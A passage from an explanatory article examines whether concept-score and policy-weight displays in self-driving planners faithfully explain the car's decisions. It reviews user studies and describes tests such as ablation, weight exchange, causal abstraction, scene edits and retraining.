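The scoring layer picks the path with the higher concept score, so the car brakes, and the dashboard shows "approaching stopped vehicle 91%". The driver will think the car braked for the vehicle, but "carry on" scored 90% for the same concept, so the choice depended on a one-point difference. That difference could come from anything in the numbers for the scene and the path, such as the car's own speed. At a different speed, "carry on" might get 91% and "brake" 90%. The car would then keep going, and the dashboard would look the same.

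Something like this probably happens in the real system. Kenny and colleagues describe the concept labels as belonging to scenes, and count each of a scene's 146 paths as a separate training example. If every path gets its scene's labels, a perfect classifier would give all 146 paths identical concepts. The scoring layer would then give them identical scores, and the planner would have no basis for choosing among them. The labels for steering and speed may differ from path to path, but in the version with eight concepts that would still allow only six combinations within one scene (three for steering times two for speed), far too few to pick one path out of 146. Yet CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, so its choice of path must depend heavily on small differences between concept scores.

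The percentages may also hide part of what the scoring layer receives. In the paper's notation, the layer takes the raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. For the yes/no concepts, raw scores of −5 and −8 become 0.7% and 0.03%, and a driver would see "under 1%" for both. But the scoring layer receives two scores that differ by 3, as much as raw scores of 0 and 3, which the dashboard would show as 50% and 95%.

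None of this refutes causal faithfulness as Kenny and colleagues define it, because the concept scores do determine the choice. But that doesn't guarantee that the concept names a driver reads describe what the scores measure. In image classification, researchers have found that even a random set of concepts can give about the same accuracy as the best concept bottleneck models, which would be very strange if the accuracy came from the concepts' meanings.

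Leakage may also explain why CW-Net's driving performance fell by less than 1%. As Ultralytics notes, a set of concepts rarely captures everything that matters for the output, which normally limits how accurate these models can be. A planner that decided from only eight or ten facts about the scene should therefore drive noticeably worse than one with access to everything. CW-Net's small loss suggests that a lot of unnamed information reaches the scoring layer. Passing only yes or no answers to that layer would stop this kind of leakage, but would probably reduce performance considerably.

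### What people learned from the display

Kenny and colleagues then tested the display on more people. In one online study, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched videos of the three track events. They chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, said how confident they were, and predicted what the car would do if something changed. Then they watched the same videos with the concept display and answered again. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved on the question about reasons, meaning they either switched to the right answer or became more confident in it. People who improved on this question also tended to make better predictions.

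The researchers chose this design because it copies the experience of the drivers on the track. But nobody saw the videos twice without the concepts, so the study can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of a second try. Most people can also guess which of two reasons matches a screen that shows "approaching stopped vehicle". They would have guessed the same way if the concept had played no part in the braking, and in the parked-vehicle video it played none, because that was the parallel version.

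A larger study had a control group. The researchers drove the car around Las Vegas with CW-Net running, and picked out six surprising moments and six ordinary ones. After excluding one person, they had 51 people who saw the videos with concepts and 48 who saw them with the car's speed and steering. After each video, the screen went blank and everyone answered six two-choice questions, four about what the car was taking in, one about why it acted as it did and one about what it would do if something changed. These are the differences between the groups, in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring the concepts:

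| Question | Surprising moments | Ordinary moments |
|---|---|---|
| What is the car taking in? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if…? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The effect size of 0.61 matters most for a safety driver. If the scores followed bell curves, a random person from the concept group would outscore a random person from the control group about two times in three. The largest effect is less impressive, since the concept group had just looked at a list of things the car might be detecting.

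Kenny and colleagues conclude that the concepts did no harm at ordinary moments, because none of those differences passed their stricter threshold for multiple comparisons. That seems too confident. With groups of this size, the 95% range for the −0.51 is roughly −0.9 to −0.1, so the display may well have made people worse at explaining ordinary driving, which is most driving. Perhaps seeing a concept with a high percentage prompts people to offer an explanation even when little is happening.

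For safety, a person drove the study's car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background and controlled nothing. The researchers selected moments when the human's driving resembled what the planner had done on the track. So when people answered "Why is the car doing that?", the human driver had caused the motion, and none of CW-Net's concepts had influenced it. The study can still measure whether the display helps people form the beliefs the researchers consider right. It can't show that those beliefs were true of the car in the video, and it gives no evidence about faithfulness.

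The researchers acknowledge that they studied one kind of planner closely and tested only four concepts that relate to other road users. They want to extend the set, perhaps without hand labelling. Tomov adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, which made it a good subject for explanations. According to The Rundown, the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A safety driver approaching a cyclist may not have that time, and nobody has yet measured whether the display leads people to take over sooner.

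## How to test a weight list against driving decisions

A list of policy weights can be tested once someone writes down what it implies. For instance, "The car braked because stop had 15%" implies that the car would not have braked without the stop policy. Researchers often leave such implications untested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for explanations of reinforcement learning agents that relied on saliency maps. They found 46 such explanations in 11 papers, and only three of the explanations came with further experimental evidence.

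Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind on two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the maps highlight a gap in the bricks. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when it moves. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight got weaker for shifts in one direction and stronger for shifts in the other.

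In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, mostly because it died earlier, but the highlight on the score changed over time in nearly the same way as before. So the score did matter, as the maps suggested, but the maps looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly. Two games and one type of agent are too few to show how often lists of policy weights mislead people, but a dashboard could mislead people in the same way.

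Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what the display highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result. For a car, that could be "stop gets a high weight near pedestrians, because the gate has learned to detect them, so the car slows down for them". These tests check different parts of such a claim:

| Test | What it measures | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
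| Recompute the action from the list | What the list leaves out | Which candidate policies shaped the action? |
| Remove one policy at a time | How much the action depended on each policy | Which candidate policies shaped the action? |
| Use the weights from another scene | Whether the weights control the action | Which candidate policies shaped the action? |
| Change one object in the scene | Effects on the weights and the action | Why did the gate weight them that way? What would have made the car act otherwise? |
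| Ask readers to predict actions | What people learn from the list | What would have made the car act otherwise? |
| Retrain from other random starts | How much the list depends on chance | Why did the gate weight them that way? |
| Drive with the altered controller | Effects over a whole manoeuvre | What would have made the car act otherwise? |

### Recomputing the action

An engineer logs each policy's weight and proposal, along with the command that reached the car, and checks whether the weighted proposals add up to that command. In the braking example, they add up to +0.12, but the command was −0.08. The difference of −0.20 is the context term, which turns throttle into braking, so the weight list fails the test.

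The engineer should report the leftover's average size over a whole drive and how often it changes throttle into braking or the reverse. A leftover of 0.02 hardly matters at full throttle, but near zero it can determine whether the car accelerates or brakes. In the 2020 model's red-light scene, the leftover was only −0.018 and the weight list gave the right direction, so the same controller can fail the test in one scene and nearly pass it in another.

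Passing the test shows that nothing outside the list contributed to the command, but it doesn't show that the weights had any influence, because a list fitted to the car's commands afterwards would also pass.

The planner in *PrismAD* (2026) would be a good candidate for this test. According to the paper, people can interpret its decisions by inspecting the contributions of three kinds of expert, which handle interactions with other road users, road geometry, and intent. The interaction expert is always active as the basic planning branch. If the weighted outputs reproduce the planned path, the contributions are complete. But an expert that is active in every scene may produce most of the ordinary driving, and testers would have to remove it to find out how much any one decision depended on it.

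### Removing one policy at a time

The earlier arithmetic removed policies under two rules, scaling up the other weights or leaving them unchanged. A third rule gives the missing weight to the largest remaining policy. These are the car's commands under each rule, including the context term, where the original command was −0.08:

| Removed | Scale up the others | Leave the others unchanged | Give its weight to the largest |
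|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −0.23 | −0.215 | −0.08 |
| Follow | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Stop | +0.10 | +0.055 | +0.10 |

Removing the stop policy produces throttle under all three rules, so we can say with some confidence that the car needed that policy to brake. We can't say that the car would have braked harder without the cruise policy, because under the third rule the follow policy replaces it and the braking doesn't change.

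The rules a tester tries for resetting the remaining weights after deleting a policy should include the one the controller itself would use. With a softmax gate, deleting a policy's score and recomputing the weights is the same as scaling up the other weights by the same factor. The gates that Wang and colleagues built keep only the top few experts and rescale their weights, so deleting one of those experts would also add the expert just below the cut-off.

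Another test keeps the policy but replaces its proposal with its average proposal over many scenes. Suppose the stop policy proposes −0.9 in every scene. The replacement then changes nothing, even though removing the policy turns braking into throttle. The car wouldn't have braked without the stop policy, but the policy's proposal didn't depend on the scene, so an engineer looking for what triggered the braking should examine the gate and the context term.

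A weight list passes if policies with larger weights also have larger effects, across many scenes and under more than one rule. The list in the braking example fails under all three rules.

Removal tests can also give false negatives when another part of the model compensates. A 2024 study from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, illustrates this with inputs rather than policies. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, set one input of a simulated driving model to zero at a time and measured its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations:

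| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Features from cameras and laser scanner | 51.66 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| List of obstacles | 94.86 |
| List of stop signs | 94.91 |
| Route command (such as "left") | 96.61 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the obstacle list is insignificant for the final plan. That seems too strong, because the model could probably detect the same obstacles through its cameras and laser scanner, and they measured greater sensitivity to the list when something was in front of the car.

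They also tried editing the inputs instead of deleting them. Changing only the route or only the target point had little effect on where the car went, although deleting either had ruined the driving. Changing both steered the car, even towards the edge of the road. A tester who had edited one input at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much. Policies can overlap in the same way, so a tester should remove pairs as well as single policies.

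### Exchanging weights between scenes

To test whether the weights control the action, an engineer can take them from one scene and force them into another. Suppose that in a different scene the gate gives cruise 10%, follow 10% and stop 80%. The engineer returns to the braking example and uses these weights, but keeps its original proposals and context term:

0.10 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.80 × (−0.9) − 0.20 = −0.86

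Changing only the weights takes the car from very light braking to nearly full braking, so the weights causally affect what the car does. A list of weights fitted after the decision would fail this test, because changing it would not change the braking.

The weights in the original list therefore affect the command, but the list is incomplete. Without the context term, the listed policies give a command of +0.12 before the exchange and −0.66 after it, both off by 0.20. But the difference between the two is −0.78, exactly the change in the car's actual command. In this controller, someone who knows the proposals can use the list to work out how different weights would change the command, even though the list alone gives the wrong command.

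Trying a range of weights shows how much of the 15% was necessary. If stop has weight *w* and cruise and follow share the rest, the command is 0.10 − 1.2*w*, so the car brakes whenever stop has more than about 8.3%. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) discusses a philosopher's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, "the car braked because stop had more than about 8%" is a better explanation than "because stop had 15%".

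### Causal abstraction

The paper by Geiger and colleagues also gives a formal standard for these tests, causal abstraction, which defines when a simple model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. The tester matches each variable in the simple model with a part of the network. In an interchange intervention, the tester then runs the network on one input, the base, while forcing a matched part to take the value it would have had on another input, the source. The tester does the same with the corresponding variable in the simple model. If the outputs match for every such exchange, the simple model is an abstraction of the network.

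Their example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed simple model checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. In the base, the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". In the source, the first pair is a square and a triangle, which don't match. If the network works like the simple model, replacing the base's answer for the first pair with the source's should change the output to "true", because both answers would then be "no match".

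Three shapes give 81 possible inputs and 6,561 base-source pairs, or 531,441 combinations if the two answers come from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to pass all of them. For trained networks, they use interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of exchanges in which the two models' outputs agree.

For the braking car, the simple model multiplies each proposal by its weight and adds the results. Its command has the opposite direction to the car's with the original weights (+0.12 against −0.08) and the same direction after the exchange (−0.66 against −0.86). With the context term added, the simple model's command matches the car's exactly in both cases. Recomputing the action is a special case of this test in which the base and the source are the same scene. Removing a policy also fits the framework, since the tester makes the same change in both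 models and compares the results.

The score depends strongly on how the errors are summarised and which scenes are paired. An average can hide a rare but dangerous mismatch, so for a car the largest error matters as well. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory leaves the choice of pairs open. An accuracy of 95% on pairs of motorway scenes is not evidence of accuracy at junctions.

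*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a proof that a tester can make any network fit any algorithm if the way of matching variables to parts of the network is flexible enough. This is a problem for claims like "the gate detects pedestrians", because the tester has to search the network for something that represents pedestrians, and a long enough search may find it even if the gate doesn't use it. Policy weights avoid the problem because each weight is already a specific number in the controller.

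### Unfamiliar combinations

Forcing new values into a network can produce states that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many methods. Such states can activate hidden circuits that play no part in normal operation, so the result may seem to confirm a wrong explanation.

How much this matters depends on what the model computes after it sets the weights. In the 2020 driving model, the only remaining steps are multiplication and addition, so an unusual set of weights can't trigger processing that is normally inactive. In the mixture that Wu and colleagues built, a decoder processes the blended features, and it may respond to an unfamiliar blend in ways it never does on the road.

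*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining a different kind of model, measures how far a forced value lies from the values the model normally produces and flags anything more than two standard deviations away. If a flagged value also has a large effect, the software warns that the effect may be spurious. For example, if the weight on stop normally averages 10% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a forced value of 80% is almost nine standard deviations away.

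But this check could miss a bad exchange, because the weights and the proposals were each normal in their original scenes and only their combination is new. Exchanging weights between two similar moments, such as just before and just after a pedestrian comes into view, would reduce the problem.

### Changing one object in the scene

If the car braked because of the pedestrian, then without her the "stop" policy should get less weight and the car should brake less. To check this, the tester removes the pedestrian, keeps everything else the same and runs the controller again. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a procedure of this type that makes at most one edit to a front-camera image and keeps the car's past motion and intended route fixed.

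The direction of the change matters too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that a fall in a benchmark score doesn't show whether a car became more cautious or less. The paper removes pedestrians from real images, confirms each removal with a detector, and compares which way the plans of six published driving models change. It also changes the lighting, which is a useful control because lighting shouldn't affect whether the car stops.

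If the action changes, the tester still has to find out how the pedestrian affected it. Combining the edit with exchanges can separate the possibilities. Suppose that without the pedestrian, the weights in the braking example become 50%, 45% and 5%, the stop policy proposes −0.3 instead of −0.9, and the context term shrinks to −0.05. The engineer can put these new values into the original scene separately or together:

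| Values taken from the scene without the pedestrian | Command | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.08 | |
| Weights only | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Proposals only | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Context term only | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| All three | +0.22 | +0.30 |

The explanation made the right prediction, since stop's weight fell and the car no longer braked. But the new weights alone account for only 0.12 of the total change of 0.30. (The separate changes add up to more than 0.30 because weights and proposals multiply, so lowering stop's weight matters less once stop itself brakes less.)

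Editing a scene can accidentally change other relevant things, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. Removing a pedestrian along with her shadow does this if the gate responds to dark patches on the road. The tester therefore has to remove the pedestrian and the bus shelter's shadow separately as well as together. Removing one suspected cause can rule it out without revealing the real one, as happened with the traffic cone on Motional's test track.

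Removal also fails when two things are each enough to stop the car. If a red light and a pedestrian on the crossing are both present, the car stays put when either is removed, so neither seems to matter. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by adding each object to an empty scene, which reveals both causes. But an oncoming car may matter only because a parked van forces the driver into the oncoming lane, and on an empty road that car would seem irrelevant. Testers should therefore both add and remove objects. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one at a time in the CARLA simulator and uses the effects as a standard for judging a planner's attention weights. Its standard could therefore miss objects that are each enough to cause the same action.

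The choice of objects to remove also limits what a test can find. Manalu and colleagues removed objects mentioned in each driving model's reasoning. This method can reveal that a named cause made no difference, but not that an unnamed one did. Anyone testing whether the gate responded to a pedestrian should also remove things the reasoning didn't mention, including the bus shelter.

### What readers can predict

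The tests so far examine the controller, so finding out whether the list helps people requires a test with human participants. All participants see the car's speed and route command, and half also see the list of policy weights. They then predict what the car will do on drives they haven't seen. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures how much the list helps them predict the car's actions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, likewise suggest comparing different kinds of explanation through user studies with objective measures of success.

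Speed and route are a demanding comparison because people can already infer a lot from them. When Li and colleagues fixed the speed input of the Baidu model at zero, it crept forward as if setting off. When they fixed it at 10 m/s, the model accelerated noticeably, although it still avoided obstacles. If people predict braking correctly 80% of the time from speed and route, and 81% when they also have the list, the list has little practical value.

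The questions should be about what the car will do a couple of seconds later, or in an altered scene. The current weights help produce the current command, so predicting that command from them is too easy. A third group should see lists taken from unrelated moments. If they do as well as the group with the real lists, people weren't using the lists' content. Results for ordinary driving and critical moments should be reported separately, because in the Las Vegas study of CW-Net's display, the concepts helped at surprising moments and may have hurt at ordinary ones.

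Passing the test shows that a weight list is useful, but a list fitted after the decisions were made could pass too. A faithful list could fail if its policies are poorly named or people don't know what each one proposes.

### Retraining the controller

An engineer can train ten copies of a controller on the same recordings from different random starts. The candidate policies are numbered arbitrarily in each copy, so the engineer first matches them across copies by comparing their proposals in a shared set of scenes. The engineer then compares the copies' weights for the matched policies in scenes where the copies' commands are nearly the same.

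If two separately trained copies of a driving policy brake equally hard but one shows "stop 15%" and the other "stop 40%", an investigator shouldn't compare these percentages across cars that run different copies. If the copies' weight lists agree, the training data and the design probably determined how they divided the driving among their candidate policies. Even then, the gates that set the weights could be responding to a misleading cue that every copy learned from the same recordings.

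Retraining can also help explain where a preference came from. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, tested this with a simulated car simple enough to give exact answers. The car chooses its actions using a table instead of a neural network. Seven features, such as speed and the gap to the nearest object, define the car's situation, and the table holds a value for each of nine combinations of steering and pedal. Every 0.2 seconds, the car takes the action with the highest value. Its full route is a 232 m loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian.

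Irfan and colleagues logged every update to the table during training. They call an update a bad experience if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or passing too close to something. They then replayed the log from the same initial table, either skipping the bad experiences or keeping them without their penalties. These are the numbers of successful drives from 40 starting positions:

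| Training stage | Complete log | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without objects | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full route | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the results differed by at most two drives. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates for the full route, so part of the collapse may come from losing that much training. The researchers didn't test this by skipping the same number of ordinary updates. This concern applies less to the last column, where the car kept every update and lost only the penalties.

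They also looked at 47 decisions from shortly before one of the altered cars failed. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the original car's different choice. In 46 cases, removing such a group, or just its penalties, made the original car choose the failing car's action. In 25 cases, a single experience was enough. In one case, the original car chose to steer left and brake rather than go straight with throttle. Going straight in that situation had taken the car off the road in training episode 435. Removing that experience changed a 6.14-point lead for steering left and braking into a 1.49-point lead for going straight.

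This explains the car's preference for that action much more fully than a weight does. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice, though in a table most of those experiences affect unrelated situations anyway. Removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases that had such experiences, so bad experiences weren't always the whole explanation.

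The result may also be fragile. On the full route, the typical gap between the two best actions was only 0.009 points, so small edits could easily reverse a choice. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once. A car actually retrained without some experiences would also have different experiences afterward. In a neural network, one update can change the output in every situation, so tracing a gate's preference this way would require estimates rather than an exact replay.

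### Driving with the altered controller

Irfan and colleagues then tested whether the explained decisions affected the outcome of the drive. They let a failing car drive up to the explained decision, then handed control to the original car. The original car completed the route in three of nine valid runs, but it failed in all nine without the experiences that explained the decision. In the other six runs, the decision came only one to four steps before the car left the road, less than a second and too late to recover. The explanation of those decisions could therefore be correct without explaining the crash.

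The same approach works for policy weights. An engineer runs the original controller and one without the stop policy on the same routes, with the same traffic, and compares collisions, stopping distances and when the two drives first differ. If the name "stop" is accurate, the altered car should run through stop lines but otherwise drive normally. If it also drifts out of its lane, the policy was doing more than stopping the car. In a related test, Pini and colleagues made the SafePathNet planner follow a single candidate throughout.

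Small differences grow during a drive. A car that accelerates by 0.1 m/s² less than before is 0.45 m behind after three seconds and 5 m behind after ten. It may then reach a traffic light after it has turned red and wait half a minute. A big difference at the end of the route therefore doesn't show that the altered policy had a big influence. Running the unaltered controller several times shows how much drives vary anyway. The engineer can also alter the controller for one second, restore it, and look mainly at the next few seconds.

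The other policies can also hide the effect of removing the stop policy. If one of them gains enough weight to stop the car at a crossing, the collision count stays the same, but the car may brake later and harder, so the engineer should measure braking as well as collisions. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, because the effects of earlier changes remain in the memory.

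### Manoeuvres that began earlier

Suppose a car pulls out to pass a cyclist, and three seconds later it is still beside her, with "cruise 90%" on the display. The car is on the other side of the road because of the weights when it pulled out, so the current weight is accurate but doesn't explain the car's position. An engineer can look for the moment that does by going back one second at a time, swapping in different weights and letting the car drive on from there. A good place to start the explanation is the latest moment when different weights would have kept the car in its lane.

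The cause may also be something that another driver did earlier. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, compare the plan a vehicle would make in the recorded scene with the plan it would make if another vehicle had not taken a particular action. They count that action as a cause if the plans differ by more than a set threshold, and they need to test only actions that came before the decision. Because they can't rerun the drivers in recorded traffic, they estimate each driver's priorities from the action the driver chose and simulate the decision. The explanation can be wrong if those estimates are wrong. An engineer with a car's own software can avoid this by rerunning the real controller in both versions of the scene.

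Some questions are about a habit rather than a single manoeuvre. Rachum and colleagues mention robotaxis that learned to brake unnecessarily hard near cyclists. Each stop may look reasonable, and only the pattern needs explaining. The researchers propose measuring how strongly a policy shows a behaviour with a single number, such as its average braking over a fixed set of scenes with cyclists. An engineer could then remove each candidate policy in turn and see which removal lowers that average.
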